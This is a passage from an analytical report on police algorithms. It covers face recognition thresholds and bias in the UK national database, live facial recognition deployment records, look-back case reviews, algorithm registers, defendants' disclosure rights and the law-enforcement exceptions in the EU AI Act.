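But police images are often much worse than the laboratory's, which were sharp and had about 200 pixels between the eyes. A blurred picture of the right person may score below 0.90, so the stricter setting would also have removed real matches. At the extreme, if every match at the old setting was correct, the police lost three quarters of their genuine leads. The truth is somewhere between these extremes, but false matches probably made up a large part of the 56%, because the database is about 100 times larger than the one in the test.

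The police could have narrowed this down in a few weeks. They had the September searches, so an analyst could have taken a random sample of those that returned a possible match only at the lower threshold and checked how many led investigators to the right person. The documents describe the results at the higher threshold as "of limited benefit", but the figures that Wilding and Boffey report count possible matches, not correct ones.

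The NPCC's lead for the database defended the reversal as a way to protect the public "from those who could cause harm", according to DESIblitz, a British Asian news site. The argument is serious, because a wrong face in a list does no damage if the operator rejects it, while a rapist whom the software misses may attack someone else. But it depends on how reliably operators reject wrong faces, which the laboratory's test did not measure.

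The council could also have combined the two thresholds, keeping the lower one for murder and rape and using the higher one for everything else. It could have required an independent second check whenever a match scored below the higher threshold. Or it could have pressed for newer software, since raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones, while a better program can reduce both kinds of error. The database was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's program, from 2020, although the company had reached version 5.9. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec said its upgrades had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias.

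A named person had the power to act. In March 2026, *Police* (Jones, 2026) explained that one chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on the NPCC's behalf, and that the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds. But that chief constable acts for the forces that wanted more leads, and no published limit prevented the reversal. A better rule would have let the council lower the threshold again only after measuring what was lost under the higher one, and with the agreement of somebody outside the police.

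Few people outside the police could have objected at the time. The Home Office received the final report in April 2025 and published it that December, 21 months after the first findings. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained that nobody had told it until the week before publication. Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025), writing for the elected officials who oversee local forces, also complained in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* that nobody had shared the failures with the communities affected.

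### Testing the Home Office's reply

The Home Office replied that two people look at every match before police act on it. A trained operator compares the faces, then an investigating officer reviews the match and looks for other evidence. The Home Office also said that police had reissued their training and guidance, and that it had bought a new algorithm.

An auditor could test the first part of this reply by giving operators planted wrong matches. The auditor should compare the results by ethnic group, because people tend to be worse at telling apart faces from groups other than their own. If operators are also worse at rejecting the faces that the software gets wrong most often, their checks will not cancel out the bias. The auditor could also follow a random sample of accepted matches and record how many were right, and whether officers found other evidence before making an arrest.

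The police's own evidence was much weaker. Wilding and Boffey report that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. But that count would not include people whom officers questioned and released, and officers might not report an arrest as a face recognition error. Preston and colleagues wrote that the lack of any known harm was "more by luck than design".

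In February 2026, Liberty (2026), a civil rights group, publicised the wrongful arrest of Alvi Choudhury, which followed a face recognition error. The next month the Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote to the home secretary (*Facial Recognition Technology*, 2026) to ask how the Home Office kept track of such arrests and how many there had been.

The Home Office had by then asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectorate reported in November 2026. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, summarises the findings. Police ran 291,341 searches of stored photographs in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. Officers sometimes relied on a match without enough other checks. Forces did not always record their searches, and kept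 some custody photographs they should have deleted.

The total is close to the Home Office's figure of 25,000 a month for the national database, so most of the searches were probably of that database. If so, forces were far from the stricter setting, at which only 14% of searches had returned anyone. The inspectors' findings also contradict the claim that officers always look for other evidence, though "some cases" could mean a handful or thousands, and the missing records make it hard to tell which.

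Each old photograph also makes the software more likely to suggest an innocent person, including someone whose picture the police had no right to keep.

### The replacement

In December 2025 the Home Office expected police to begin trying out the new algorithm, made by the French company Idemia, in early 2026. In late March, Jones said this would happen "in the coming months" as part of a £26 million national system. The inspectors were still describing a biased algorithm in November 2026, which suggests the old one remained in use at least until their inspection.

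The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether police would have to stay within the settings at which the new algorithm had shown no significant bias. The old software also had a setting with no false matches in the test, and forces gave up a stricter setting within weeks because it produced fewer leads. They could do the same again unless somebody sets the permitted range in advance.

Even the best programs need limits. According to work by the Federation of American Scientists, cited by CaraComp, the top-performing system as of March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

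### Essex and Los Angeles

Essex Police acted more decisively when Cambridge's test raised concerns about bias in the force's live cameras. It last deployed its vans on 26 August 2025 before pausing, and did not send them out again until April 2026. The pause protected people while the force looked for the cause, but Biometric Update reported that the public learned of the pause only in March 2026, when the ICO published its audit.

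The force started using the system again after Corsight changed the algorithm. There have been no false matches since then, but this cannot show whether the system still identifies Black people on the watchlist more often than others. To find out, the force would have to test the new version by sending volunteers past its own cameras again.

Essex could also pause more easily because only one force lost the use of a few vans, whereas switching off the national database search would have taken a tool away from every force. The police should therefore agree in advance on a fallback for any system that many people depend on, such as a stricter threshold with exceptions for the most serious crimes. Otherwise, the disruption that stopping would cause becomes a reason to change nothing.

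Los Angeles ended Operation LASER, a programme begun in 2011 in which police scored people and kept watch on those with the highest scores. People received points for gang membership, for being on parole or probation, and for past arrests involving violence or guns. Police also added a point for each recent contact with officers, so being stopped could make a person more likely to be stopped again.

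The police inspector general reviewed the programme in March 2019. He found that 44% of the people on the list had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and that about half had no arrests for gun crimes. Police in different parts of the city chose people in different ways, and the records were too inconsistent to show whether the programme had reduced crime. The police had already suspended the list in August 2018. In April 2019 the chief, Michel Moore, ended the rest of the programme, which also sent officers to supposed hot spots.

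The inspector general showed that, after eight years, the police could not demonstrate that the programme picked the right people or prevented crime. He had no error rate like the laboratory's, but his finding was a good enough reason to end the programme, because officers were using it to decide whom to watch and stop.

An audit does not always have this effect. The same review also could not establish whether PredPol, the city's crime forecasting software, worked, but the police kept it for another year. When they dropped it, they blamed the pandemic's effect on their budget. Campaigners later argued that a new programme shared many of the old ones' flaws. An order to end a system should therefore describe both the product and the practice, such as scoring people by their contacts with police.

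### Going back over past cases

Stopping or fixing a system does nothing for people it has already harmed. A look-back review searches past cases for those in which the fault may have contributed to a stop, an arrest or a conviction. For a face search system, it could work like this:

1. The reviewers establish when the fault began and which versions and settings it affected.
2. They list every search in that period and link each one to any arrest or charge that followed.
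3. They run the searches again with a corrected system and note where the result changes.
4. They read those case files to see what other evidence the police had, and whether they found it before or after the match.
5. They tell the people affected, their lawyers and the prosecutors about any case in which the match mattered, and correct the police records.
6. They publish how many cases they reviewed and how many they changed.

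Someone other than the original investigators should read the files, since an officer who was sure of a suspect in 2024 will probably still find the evidence convincing. The reviewers should also check cases that ended in guilty pleas, because no jury weighed the match in those cases.

The main objection to examining past searches is the staff time it would take. Between the reversal of the threshold in late 2024 and publication in December 2025, police ran roughly 350,000 searches of the national database. If 56% returned someone, 196,000 would need examining. At half an hour each, this would take 98,000 hours, or a year's work for about 60 people who would otherwise be investigating new crimes.

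Starting with a random sample takes less work. Suppose the reviewers examine 1,000 of the 196,000 searches and find five that led police to arrest or question the wrong person. The true rate is probably between about 0.2% and 1.2%, or roughly 300 to 2,300 people. This would be enough to justify a full review, but it would identify only five of those people. If the reviewers found no cases in the sample, up to about 600 could still exist, and the police would have to decide whether to keep looking. They could begin with people who spent time in custody and groups with the highest error rates.

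Rerunning a face search is difficult because reviewers need the original image and the database as it was on the day of the search, and police add and delete photographs all the time. Queensland's laboratory could recalculate its DNA results after finding an error in STRmix because it still had the data from each case. The British inspectors found that some face searches had left no record, so no review could find everyone affected.

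Narrowing a review also helps. Detroit agreed to review only the cases since 2017 in which it had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. This leaves out people whom officers merely stopped or questioned, but it covers some of the people an error could harm most.

A look-back can also help the police. When the Home Office tested the 2021 update to the database's search software, it reported seven times as many correct matches as before. If the next program brings even a small part of that improvement, using it to rerun old images from unsolved cases could identify offenders the previous program missed.

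## Publishing what the police use and what it produces

A look-back review may tell someone that software led to their arrest, but only years later. Police can disclose much of this information earlier, and what they should disclose depends on who needs it. A councillor deciding whether to renew a contract wants to know what the product does and how it performed in tests. Someone who lives near the high street wants to know how often police bring cameras there and how many people officers stop. A man charged with robbery wants to know whether software picked out his face, and which other faces it picked out.

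| Level | What police would disclose | Who needs it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Purpose, maker, version and test results | Elected officials, buyers, journalists | Whether officers use it as described |
| Deployment | Places, dates, alerts, errors, stops and arrests | Residents, oversight bodies, researchers | Whom the errors affected |
| Case | The use of software in this case, and its output | Suspects, defence lawyers, judges | How often the same thing happens to others |

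Most outputs of police systems are about identifiable people, which makes them hard to publish. A face search, for example, returns a row of photographs, nearly all of people who had nothing to do with the crime. Publishing them would do the most harm to the people the software wrongly picked out. The public therefore usually gets totals, or records without names and faces, such as the Chicago risk scores that journalists analysed in 2017. An auditor can see the full records in confidence, and a defendant can see the ones from their own case.

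Even a total can identify someone if it is small enough. If a force reports one alert and one arrest on a particular street one afternoon, anyone who saw the arrest knows that the person was on a watchlist. Adding the person's age and ethnicity would make them easier to identify, so a force can publish those details once a year for all its deployments together.

### Registers of systems

An algorithm register lists the automated systems that public bodies use, with standard facts about each. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened two of the first in 2020, and a 2024 report counted 69 worldwide, according to Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*. Most registers describe what a system does, but few cover its risks, outside evaluations of it or how to appeal against its results.

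The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that the British government first published in 2021. A public body uses it to write a short summary of a tool for general readers and a longer section for specialists, which covers who is responsible for the tool, who supplied it, what data it uses, how staff use its output and what risks the body has assessed. In 2024 the government made the template compulsory for central departments and for some agencies that deal directly with the public. The requirement can apply to the Home Office when it buys a national system, but it does not cover police forces, including those that buy their own cameras. Forces can publish a record voluntarily, as Hampshire and Thames Valley police did during the pilot for a tool that assesses the risk of domestic abuse.

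The Netherlands has one public register for all levels of government. Each entry describes the algorithm's purpose, its legal basis, its data and the role people play in the decision. No law required public bodies to use the register when it opened in 2022, and two years later it contained only 5% of the AI systems that the Court of Audit counted. The Court identified the missing systems by asking the organisations directly. Someone who reads only the register can't tell whether the police have listed all their systems.

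### How the American inventories changed

US federal agencies have to publish yearly inventories of their AI systems. The inventories cover the Justice Department and Homeland Security, but not city police or county sheriffs, who do most American policing. They matter here mainly as a test of what happens when a government runs a compulsory register for several years.

Das and colleagues compared the inventories for 2023, 2024 and 2025, which grew from 710 entries to 3,611. They had to reconstruct each system's history because the 2024 file had no identification numbers and agencies often changed names. They first linked entries with matching numbers or titles. For the rest, a program scored how similar the titles and descriptions were, and one researcher accepted or rejected the most likely pairs. This produced 1,332 matches between 2024 and 2025. The researchers compared answers only where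 the rules required one in both years, so that they did not count an answer as missing when the agency no longer had to give it.

In 2024 agencies had to state whether a system's documentation was available and whether the system could act without direct human involvement. The 2025 inventory dropped both questions. Only 17% of entries in the 2024 inventory reported complete documentation.

Other information disappeared because agencies reclassified their systems. Of 272 matched systems that agencies had described in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety, 44 were no longer "high-impact" in 2025, so agencies did not have to report on monitoring or appeals for them. Agencies had to justify putting a system in a middle category, "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", but could move one straight to "not high-impact" without giving a reason. They gave none for 18 of the 28 systems they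 moved straight to "not high-impact".

The justifications that agencies did write were often uninformative. The Justice Department gave the same sentence for all 32 of its systems in the middle category, including LexisNexis Accurint, a tool for looking up records about people. The department described Accurint's outputs identically in both years, but after the change it no longer had to answer a question about impact assessment that it had left blank in 2024. Homeland Security justified one classification by saying that analysts could use the results only as investigative leads, an argument police also make about face matches.

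Agencies also changed their answers about systems that stayed on the list. The Hurricane Score, which immigration officers used when setting requirements for people under supervision, is the clearest example:

| | 2024 entry | 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Possible problems | False positives and bias | False positives |
| Demographic data used | Included country of origin | Did not include it |
| Challenging the outcome | An established process | The law rules out an appeal |

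Homeland Security gave no reason for these changes, and someone who read only the 2025 entry would not know they had happened. The department retired the score in July 2026.

The inventories became more complete on paper. But for four questions that applied in both years, the Justice Department supplied 89% of the new answers, and the Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 84% of the answers that were no longer given. Changes in how two departments filled in the form could therefore look like a change in the openness of the whole government.

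The study covers only what agencies reported about their systems, so some of the new answers may be corrections rather than changes in practice. It has little evidence on the questions that matter most, because only 26 matched systems had to report on impact assessments in both years. The missing explanations are still a problem, and an easy one to fix. Das and colleagues recommend giving each system a permanent number, keeping old answers visible and requiring a reason for every reclassification. A police force could do this with a dated list of changes on its web page. If British police chiefs had kept such a list for the national face database, the public could have seen in 2024 that they had raised the threshold and then lowered it a month later.

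### What sellers tell their customers

A police force that buys software can publish only what it knows, and much of that comes from the seller. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the "AI FactSheet", a form with 23 open questions that American cities use to get information from sellers. It comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments. The researchers scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from companies and ten from public agencies. None of the ten worked for the police, and many of the products were tools such as chatbots and software for reviewing building permits.

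City staff could usually learn what a product was for, but rarely how well it worked. Sixteen of the 39 FactSheets got the top score on intended uses and limits. In 21 FactSheets the seller reported no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. One seller reported 90% accuracy from "internal testing" without describing the test. No seller had used publicly available test data, so a city could not fairly compare two products.

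Sellers were just as vague about their training data. One wrote that its model had learned from "tens of thousands of images", but a police buyer could not tell from this whether those images resembled footage from a shop camera at night.

The sellers had understandable reasons for being vague. The coalition publishes many of the forms, so sellers treated them partly as advertisements and worried that competitors would read them. Asked about performance, one wrote that its product cut the time it takes to write a report by 70 to 90%. Others had built their product on another company's language model and did not know what data it had been trained on. Some buyers didn't want technical detail either, including a city employee who only wanted to know "how does it solve the problem?"

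These sellers answered open questions on a form that competitors might read. They might disclose more in confidence or if a sale depended on it, but the study cannot show how much more. Kuehnert and colleagues found that FactSheets worked best when they started a conversation in which staff could follow up on weak answers.

A police force can also ask narrower questions, because a seller can answer "How accurate is your product?" vaguely. The force can ask for the false positive identification rate, the threshold at which it was measured, the number of photographs searched, and who ran the test. Anyone can then see which of these the seller has left out. The force can put the answers in its register entry, along with the results of its own tests.

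### Counting alerts and errors

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) has a row for each time London's main police force used its live facial recognition cameras. Each row gives the place, date, purpose, watchlist size, threshold, numbers of alerts, errors and arrests, and an estimate of how many faces the cameras scanned. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) has nearly the same columns but leaves out the threshold, so a reader cannot tell which laboratory results apply.

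On 26 June 2026 the Met's cameras saw about 5,414 faces in Harlesden, in north-west London, and raised six alerts, one of them false. The Met reported a false alert rate of 0.018%. This follows the official definition in the College of Policing's *Terminology*, which divides false alerts by everyone who passes the cameras. Dividing by the number of alerts gives a very different figure:

False alerts per face = 1 ÷ 5,414 ≈ 0.018%

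Share of alerts that were false = 1 ÷ 6 ≈ 17%

The first figure matters to passers-by, and the second to an officer who has just received an alert. Police prefer to quote the first. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, for example, compares 12 false alerts in a year with more than three million faces.

A facial recognition trial at London railway stations shows why the public needs both. By June 2026 the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. The error rate per face scanned was very low, but every alert was wrong. By late September the trial had cost £320,000 and covered more than 500,000 faces, with still only one false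 match and no arrests directly from the cameras, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

The Met's own results are much better. Its figures for 6 January to 16 October 2026 add up to 295 deployments, about 4.65 million faces and 2,878 alerts. It classed 17 of those alerts as false, which is 0.6% of alerts, or one false alert for roughly every 270,000 faces.

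The real share of false alerts may be somewhat higher. The record has separate columns for unconfirmed true alerts and unconfirmed false alerts, presumably for cases where officers never established who the person was. The Met put 49 alerts in the "true" column and none in the "false" one. If all 49 were wrong, the share of false alerts would be 2.3%. That would still be a good result, but readers should see the range.

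The record also contains mistakes. On 1 October in Uxbridge there was one false alert among 12,308 faces, a rate of 0.008%, but the Met printed 0.00008%, which is a hundred times too low. In Bromley two days earlier there were seven alerts and four arrests, but the Met classed none of the alerts as true or false. A spreadsheet that calculated the rate itself and rejected rows whose numbers did not add up would have avoided both mistakes.

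### What the London record leaves out

Readers cannot use these rows to check whether errors fall more heavily on one ethnic group. But the Met publishes that information for the year as a whole, and its 2024–25 figures showed that eight of the ten people who set off false alerts were Black. Officers did not stop four of the ten, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

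The rows don't show what people were wanted for either. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that over a quarter of the 962 arrests that year were of people involved in violence against women and girls. The reasons for the other arrests are also relevant to whether the cameras are worth using.

It is also hard to learn what the cameras cost. Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using them, asked how many officers attend deployments and how much deployments cost. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) reports that the force refused to give officer numbers and that Garbett was told it does not collate specific costs. The railway trial suggests that a force can at least produce an overall cost figure.

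Garbett counts 1,130 arrests in 2025 and 925 people whom officers stopped without taking further action. Not all of those 925 stops were errors. Watchlists include people under court orders, such as sex offenders, and an officer may check that such a person is obeying the order and let them go. But a reader can't tell these checks from stops that achieved nothing. The people stopped may have no record of it, because the police do not have to make one when they stop and speak to someone.

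The Met also does not have to record why it decides against using the cameras, as it explained in reply to an information request about a march in central London. An auditor checking whether the force chooses its locations fairly would therefore see only the places it picked.

### A model entry

This invented entry would fill most of these gaps:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Place and time | Market Street, 3 March, 10:00 to 15:00 |
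| Reason for choosing it | Robberies in the past three months |
| Software, version and threshold | Product A, version 4.2, 0.64 |
| Images on the watchlist | 6,000 |
| Faces scanned (estimate) | 12,000 |
| Alerts | 10 |
| Confirmed correct | 7 |
| Confirmed false | 2 |
| Never confirmed | 1 |
| People stopped | 9 |
| Arrests | 4, all for robbery or theft |
| Other action | 1 |
| No further action | 4: two wrong matches and two checks on court orders |
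| Officers and cost | 14 officers, £6,000 |
| Latest test with volunteers | Found 51 of 100 people on the watchlist |
| Corrections to this entry | None |

Anyone can now calculate both rates:

False alerts per face = 2 ÷ 12,000 ≈ 0.017%, or 1 in 6,000

Share of alerts that were false = at least 2 ÷ 10 = 20%, and at most 3 ÷ 10 = 30%

The upper figure applies if the unconfirmed alert was wrong. Readers can check the entry because the three kinds of alert should add up to ten and the outcomes of the stops to nine. The entry includes the line about volunteers because records of alerts cannot show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed.

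### How a face match disappears from a case file

None of these figures would help Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. She needed to know what had happened in her own case. Rouse, in *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology*, describes how police can hide that, sometimes without writing anything false:

1. An officer runs a picture from a security camera through face recognition software.
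2. The officer chooses one of the faces it returns and puts it in a photo lineup with pictures of people known to be innocent.
3. A witness picks that face.
4. The officer reports that a witness identified the suspect, and does not mention the search.

The defence lawyer now has what looks like an ordinary eyewitness case and no reason to ask about software. Rouse calls this "witness-washing" and argues that it explains why American courts have examined the technology so little. Police first used the technology to identify suspects in 2001. By early 2025, Rouse had found only three appeal rulings about it, none of which assessed its reliability.

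A lineup built on a face search mostly repeats the software's choice, as in Robert Williams's case, even if the police regard the search as only a tip and the witness as the real evidence. Witnesses also make many mistakes when no software is involved. In one study that Rouse cites, about 37% of them picked a person whom the police knew to be innocent.

When police hide a face search, they can also hide evidence that would help the defendant. Richard Jones spent about 17 years in prison for a robbery before other prisoners happened to tell him about a man who looked just like him and had lived at an address linked to the crime. The witness could not tell the two men apart in side-by-side photographs. A face search produces a list of possible doubles in seconds, and a defence lawyer with that list could check where each of them was at the time of the crime.

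### What defendants have a right to know

New Jersey police investigating a robbery sent an image to the New York Police Department, where an analyst searched for a match with facial recognition software and suggested Francisco Arteaga. Two witnesses then picked him from photo lineups. Arteaga knew about the search, and his lawyers asked for details of it and of the software, but the trial judge refused the request. In 2023 an appeal court reversed that decision in *State v. Arteaga*, accepting that the details could help him to challenge the investigation or to argue that somebody else had committed the robbery.

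The ruling covered what Arteaga could see and did not decide whether the software was reliable. It also did little for defendants who did not know about a search in their case. The state's Supreme Court addressed that problem in June 2026 by requiring prosecutors to disclose any use of face recognition.

Washington State in 2020 and Colorado in 2022 passed laws that require agencies to tell defendants, in good time before trial, if face recognition was used on them. Maryland's more specific law, in force since October 2024, requires prosecutors to disclose which systems and databases police searched and the results that led to further investigation.

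How much these laws protect people depends on their details. Disclosure "before trial" may come too late for the many defendants who plead guilty early. If police have to hand over only the results they followed up, the defence may never see the other faces on the list, one of which could be the real culprit's. A right that belongs only to defendants doesn't help people whom police arrest and release without charge.

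A useful notice would therefore go to anyone police arrest or charge after a search, before they have to decide how to plead. It would contain:

- the image that police searched with, and any edits they made to it
- the software, version, threshold and database
- the full list of results, with scores
- the name of the person who chose one of them, and the reasons for the choice
- the date of the search and the dates on which police obtained each other piece of evidence.

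The last item would let the defence see whether the other evidence was independent or police found it only by showing a witness the software's choice. The list of results raises a privacy problem because it shows people who are probably innocent. A judge can deal with this by letting only the defence lawyers and their experts see the faces.

### Whether access to evidence changes outcomes

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, collected 168 legal cases from 19 countries in which people challenged decisions that algorithms had influenced. Most were about things like jobs, credit, housing and benefits, and relatively few were criminal cases. Stewart recorded how much evidence each challenger obtained about the system and whether the challenge succeeded, counting any settlement of at least $50,000 as a success. These are the 120 cases that had finished:

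| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

All six challenges that failed despite full access were against online platforms, which American law largely protects from claims over what their users post. Challengers also failed in all four cases where they received a detailed explanation of the decision but no means of checking it.

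The gap is large, but it does not show that giving people evidence makes them win. Lawyers avoid cases they cannot prove, and a judge may be more willing to order disclosure when a case already looks strong. Stewart acknowledges both problems. A third is that, in borderline cases, he counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. People who can do that probably have a better case to begin with.

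The success rate for cases without access is also uncertain. It rests on only 11 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 40%. Stewart coded every case alone, and another of his tables lists 12 failures without access, while this one lists ten. The survey supports the modest conclusion that people who challenged an algorithm in court without seeing any evidence about it rarely won.

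Without the evidence, defendants and their lawyers cannot tell whether they could win. Some defendants would see strong evidence against them and plead guilty, which is also a proper result, so the argument for telling them does not depend on how many would win.

Stewart also proposes letting people change a system's inputs to see whether its output changes. Someone with a high risk score could find out whether a different address would have lowered it. In a face recognition case, the defence could ask for a second search using another frame from the same video. If the defendant came first in the original search but fortieth in the new one, the match depended heavily on which frame the officer chose. A neutral analyst could run the search and report only the defendant's rank and score, so nobody would have to hand over other people's photographs.

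## Writing the exceptions to disclosure

Police sometimes have good reasons to withhold information, such as protecting the innocent people in a face search, so laws that require disclosure make exceptions. If an exception is too broad, police can use it to withhold nearly everything the law was meant to make public.

Most exceptions rest on one of five grounds:

| Ground | What it protects | Facts it usually covers | Facts it rarely covers |
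|---|---|---|---|
| Live investigations | Evidence, witnesses and the chance of an arrest | Who is on tonight's watchlist | How many people were on last month's |
| Methods that offenders could evade | Police tactics | The position of a hidden camera | That police use such cameras, their error rates, what an audit found |
| National security | Intelligence sources and operations | The targets of a counter-terrorism search | Ordinary police use of the same software |
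| Personal data | The privacy and safety of people in the records | The faces a search returned, the address of a family with a gunshot sensor on its roof | Totals too large to identify anyone |
| Trade secrets | The maker's investment | Source code | The price, the version and the test results |

The last two columns often describe the same system, so an exception should apply to particular facts rather than to a whole system. For example, a murder suspect who learned that he was on a watchlist would avoid the cameras, but that does not justify hiding how long the list is or who made the software.

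Error rates are less clear-cut. A wanted man might take more risks if he read that the cameras in Essex had found only about half of the people on a test watchlist, but the figure would not help him evade the cameras. The rate of false alerts on innocent people would be of no use to him. The hardest case is a specific weakness, such as a camera angle at which the software fails. An auditor could report it to the police and the maker immediately and publish it once they have fixed it, as security researchers often do with flaws in ordinary software.

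### The closed part of the EU's register

Article 49 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to register high-risk systems in an EU database and public authorities to register their use of them. According to Recital 131 in the Act's preamble, one aim of the database is to increase transparency towards the public, who will be able to search it free of charge.

Article 49(4) makes an exception for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Their systems go into a "secure non-public section", with fewer details. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the July 2026 amendments, contains the full list of fields. After those amendments, the closed section works like this:

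| Who registers | What they enter | What they leave out, though others must enter it |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of a high-risk system | Contact details, the system's name and purpose, whether it is still in use, the countries where it is available | What data it uses and how it works, any outside assessor's certificate, the declaration that it meets the Act, instructions for use |
| Maker that has decided a listed system is not high-risk | Contact details, the system's name and purpose, whether it is still in use | The legal condition that makes it exempt |
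| Police force or other authority using a system | Contact details and a link to the maker's entry | Summaries of its assessments of the risks to people's rights and privacy |
| Maker testing a system in real conditions | An identification number, who is involved, a brief description, whether the test has stopped | A summary of the test plan |

Only the European Commission and the national authorities that supervise police AI, normally data protection authorities, can read these entries, so journalists, members of parliament and defence lawyers have no access. Under Recital 131, each national authority sees only its own country's part. If the Dutch authority found a serious fault in a product, it could see which countries the maker had sold it in, but not which foreign police forces were using it.

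This closed register holds less detail than a public one, although it could safely hold more. The supervising authority can demand further documents, but an entry with only a name and a purpose does little to help it decide which systems to investigate. Under the amended Article 77 published on EUR-Lex, an equality body can also ask that authority for documents it needs, but it may not know what to ask for.

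The Commission's proposed amendments would have ended registration for listed systems whose makers judge them not to be high-risk, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Lawmakers kept the duty to register but required less information, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They also deleted from the public form the maker's summary of why it judged the system not to be high-risk.

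Gunshot detectors, number-plate readers and burglary forecasts will not appear in either section, because the Commission does not class them as high-risk. Systems that police already use when the high-risk rules start in December 2027 may not appear until August 2030, unless their design changes significantly.

### The case for closing it

National governments wanted this secrecy. The Council of the EU, which represents them, agreed its position on the Act in December 2022 and explained that its changes for police reflected the need to keep "sensitive operational data" confidential. That need would justify withholding where police are using a system or whom they are looking for, but the public form doesn't require either.

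Police could argue more convincingly that a criminal gang that knew which face recognition program a force used might buy a copy and practise evading it. This is possible, but few offenders have the money or patience, and public tenders often reveal the supplier anyway.

In *Automating Authority*, a report for the civil liberties group Statewatch, Jones and Lanneau (2025) call the result a "silicon curtain". They accept that police may need to keep the details of particular investigations secret, but argue that the public should be able to know and debate the methods available to police. They also obtained a document in which an informal group of senior European police officers took credit for changing governments' position on several points, including the mandatory publication of police AI systems. The officers may have exaggerated their influence, but the final law contains the exception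 they wanted.

Jones and Lanneau's most practical criticism concerns the term "sensitive operational data". The Act defines it as data about police work whose disclosure "could jeopardise the integrity of criminal proceedings". This is a harm test, but they point out that the definition leaves open who applies it. Other provisions use the same term to limit what supervisors can see. If police decide which data are sensitive, they could withhold evidence of faults from the supervisors who are supposed to find them.

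Article 59 of the Act contains a narrower exception. The article lets developers reuse personal data to test certain systems under an authority's supervision if a short summary of the project appears on the authority's website. For police projects, the summary can leave out sensitive operational data, but the rest must be public. The exception for the register could have been limited in the same way.

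### When police can conceal that they are using AI

Article 50 of the Act, which has applied since August 2026, contains four duties to reveal the use of AI. Each has an exception for fighting crime:

| What makers or users must normally reveal | When the exception applies |
|---|---|
| That someone is dealing with AI, such as a chatbot | The law authorises the system for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, with safeguards, and the public does not use it to report crimes |
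| That AI made or altered a text, image, recording or video, through a machine-readable mark | The law authorises it for the same purposes |
| That software is reading people's emotions or sorting them into categories by their faces or bodies | The law permits it for detecting, preventing or investigating crime, with safeguards |
| That AI made a deepfake, or a text informing the public about matters of public interest | The law authorises the use for the same purposes as in the first row |

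Face matching is not in the table because Article 50 covers sorting people into categories, such as age groups, and not identifying them.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply these exceptions. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026 and planned to adopt them formally once all the translations were ready. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

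Under the guidelines, police could run a chatbot that poses as a buyer of stolen goods without revealing that it is software. A chatbot that takes crime reports on a police website would still have to identify itself as software. If police used one system for both jobs, the exception would cover only the undercover work. The law that authorises this secrecy must set out the purposes, circumstances and safeguards, but it does not have to name the system. Police may secretly use software that reads emotions only if the law permits them to use it, but the law does not have to explicitly authorise the secrecy.

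A draft of the guidelines would have extended the first exception to private companies, such as security firms and banks, if a law authorised them to fight crime. The blogger ava objected in *concerning law enforcement exemptions in the draft AI act transparency guidelines* that this would blur the distinction between criminal investigation and ordinary fraud checks. The final text mentions only public authorities. Ava's other objection, that no judge has to approve each use, still applies to the final text.

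The exceptions do not change national rules on evidence. A suspect may not learn during the investigation that the "buyer" was a chatbot, but the defence may be entitled to know before trial.

The exception to the requirement to mark text could also cover software that drafts police reports. The European Commission considers that an AI-written summary needs a mark but a plain transcript does not. But if the law authorises police to use the software for investigations, its maker can omit the mark.

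### Freedom of information in the United States and Britain

Freedom-of-information laws let anyone ask a public body for its records. Their exceptions usually demand more from the police than the EU's register does:

| | What the agency has to show | Can the public interest outweigh the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| US freedom of information, investigative techniques | Release would reveal a technique and foreseeably cause harm | No |
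| UK freedom of information, law enforcement | Release would hinder police work, or would be likely to | Yes |
| US federal AI inventories | Law or policy protects the information | No |
| EU register, police systems | Nothing, because these entries are closed automatically | No |

The US Freedom of Information Act has six exemptions for law enforcement records. Exemption 7(E), the most important for software, covers investigative techniques and procedures, and guidelines whose release could help people break the law. Courts disagree about whether an agency must show that risk for techniques and procedures too. The federal appeals court in New York held in 2010 that it need not, while the one in Washington, D.C. requires agencies to show the risk but requires little to meet that standard. Since 2016, agencies have also had to foresee some harm from releasing a record in order to withhold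 it under the exemption. The Act does not cover city police or sheriffs, who are subject to state laws instead.

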